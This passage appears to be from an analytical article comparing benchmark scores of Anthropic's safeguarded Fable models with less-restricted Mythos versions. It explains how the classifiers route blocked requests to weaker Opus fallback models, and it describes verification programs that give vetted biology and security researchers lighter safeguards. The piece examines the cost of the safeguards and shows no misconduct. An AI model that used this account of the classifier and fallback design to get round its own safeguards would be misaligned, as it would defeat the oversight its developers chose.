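| Same model with fewer safeguards | 65.5 (June classifier) | 60.9 (Mythos 5.1) | 75.3 (Mythos 5.2) |
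| Model on general sale | 54.8 | 55.8 | 74.6 |
| Next best model in the comparison | 45.3 (Opus 4.8) | 52.3 (Opus 5) | 68.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Loss from the safeguards | 10.7 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Lead that remained | 9.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

*In per cent and percentage points. The first column is from Mercor and the others from Anthropic; the last two rows are differences.*

The version on sale, with its safeguards, ranked first every time, but in July and September the safeguards removed more than half of the lead the model would otherwise have had. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) had announced that lead three weeks before it halved.

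The November figures are from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The loss of 0.7 points is smaller than the test's uncertainty, which Anthropic put at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model in September. It also can't be read as part of a trend, because each column uses a different test. Terminal-Bench-Science covers research tasks, while Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers general command-line work. The November table gives scores for both versions on only one test. For cybersecurity and protein design, it lists only Mythos 5.2, so there is no published comparison with Fable 5.2 in the fields where the safeguards have the most effect.

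When Fable's classifiers block a request, an Opus model answers it instead. The combination should therefore score no worse than that Opus model alone, unless switching models partway through a task does harm. This limits how much of its lead Fable could lose in July and September, when the runner-up was also from the Opus family. Fable with fallback can still score below other companies' models, as it did against GPT-5.5 on Agents' Last Exam.

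The fallback model can also be outdated. Fable 5.2 still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security, although Anthropic has since released the stronger Opus 5.5. Anthropic presumably does this deliberately, since a stronger fallback would restore some of the ability that the classifier is meant to withhold.

Anthropic lists public scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the runner-up in November, but they don't show how much capability Astra's safeguards remove. Measuring that would require a score for Astra without safeguards on the same tasks. The only sign of such a version is an entry called GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, compared with 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. The laboratories used different tasks for that test, so the comparison means little. OpenAI had a policy similar to Anthropic's by June, when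 Axios reported that it gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

### Access for people with a reason

Professionals whose whole subject is blocked can only turn to the less restricted version. Anthropic announced in June that biomedical researchers could join an access scheme within weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described life-science research as blocked in the company's most capable model and an access scheme as one of its highest priorities. By 1 September, twelve weeks after the launch, the first participants had joined what became the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic ran the program in partnership with the US government, and at that point Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

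A parallel Cyber Verification Program covers security work. It first gave vetted teams versions of Opus and Sonnet with lighter safeguards, and now also includes Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in both fields to apply, and the two models cost the same.

The schemes exclude many of the same people, such as students, as the two-model scheme proposed for unlearning. The people they admit benefit only in their own field. For example, a life scientist gets safeguards suited to research and development, while the other safeguards stay in place.

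Anthropic also gives customers some of the restricted ability without vetting each of them. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and to check whether the company has fixed them. Help Net Security reports that business customers can use it even if they are outside the Cyber Verification Program. They can use the model for these tasks but can't talk to it freely.
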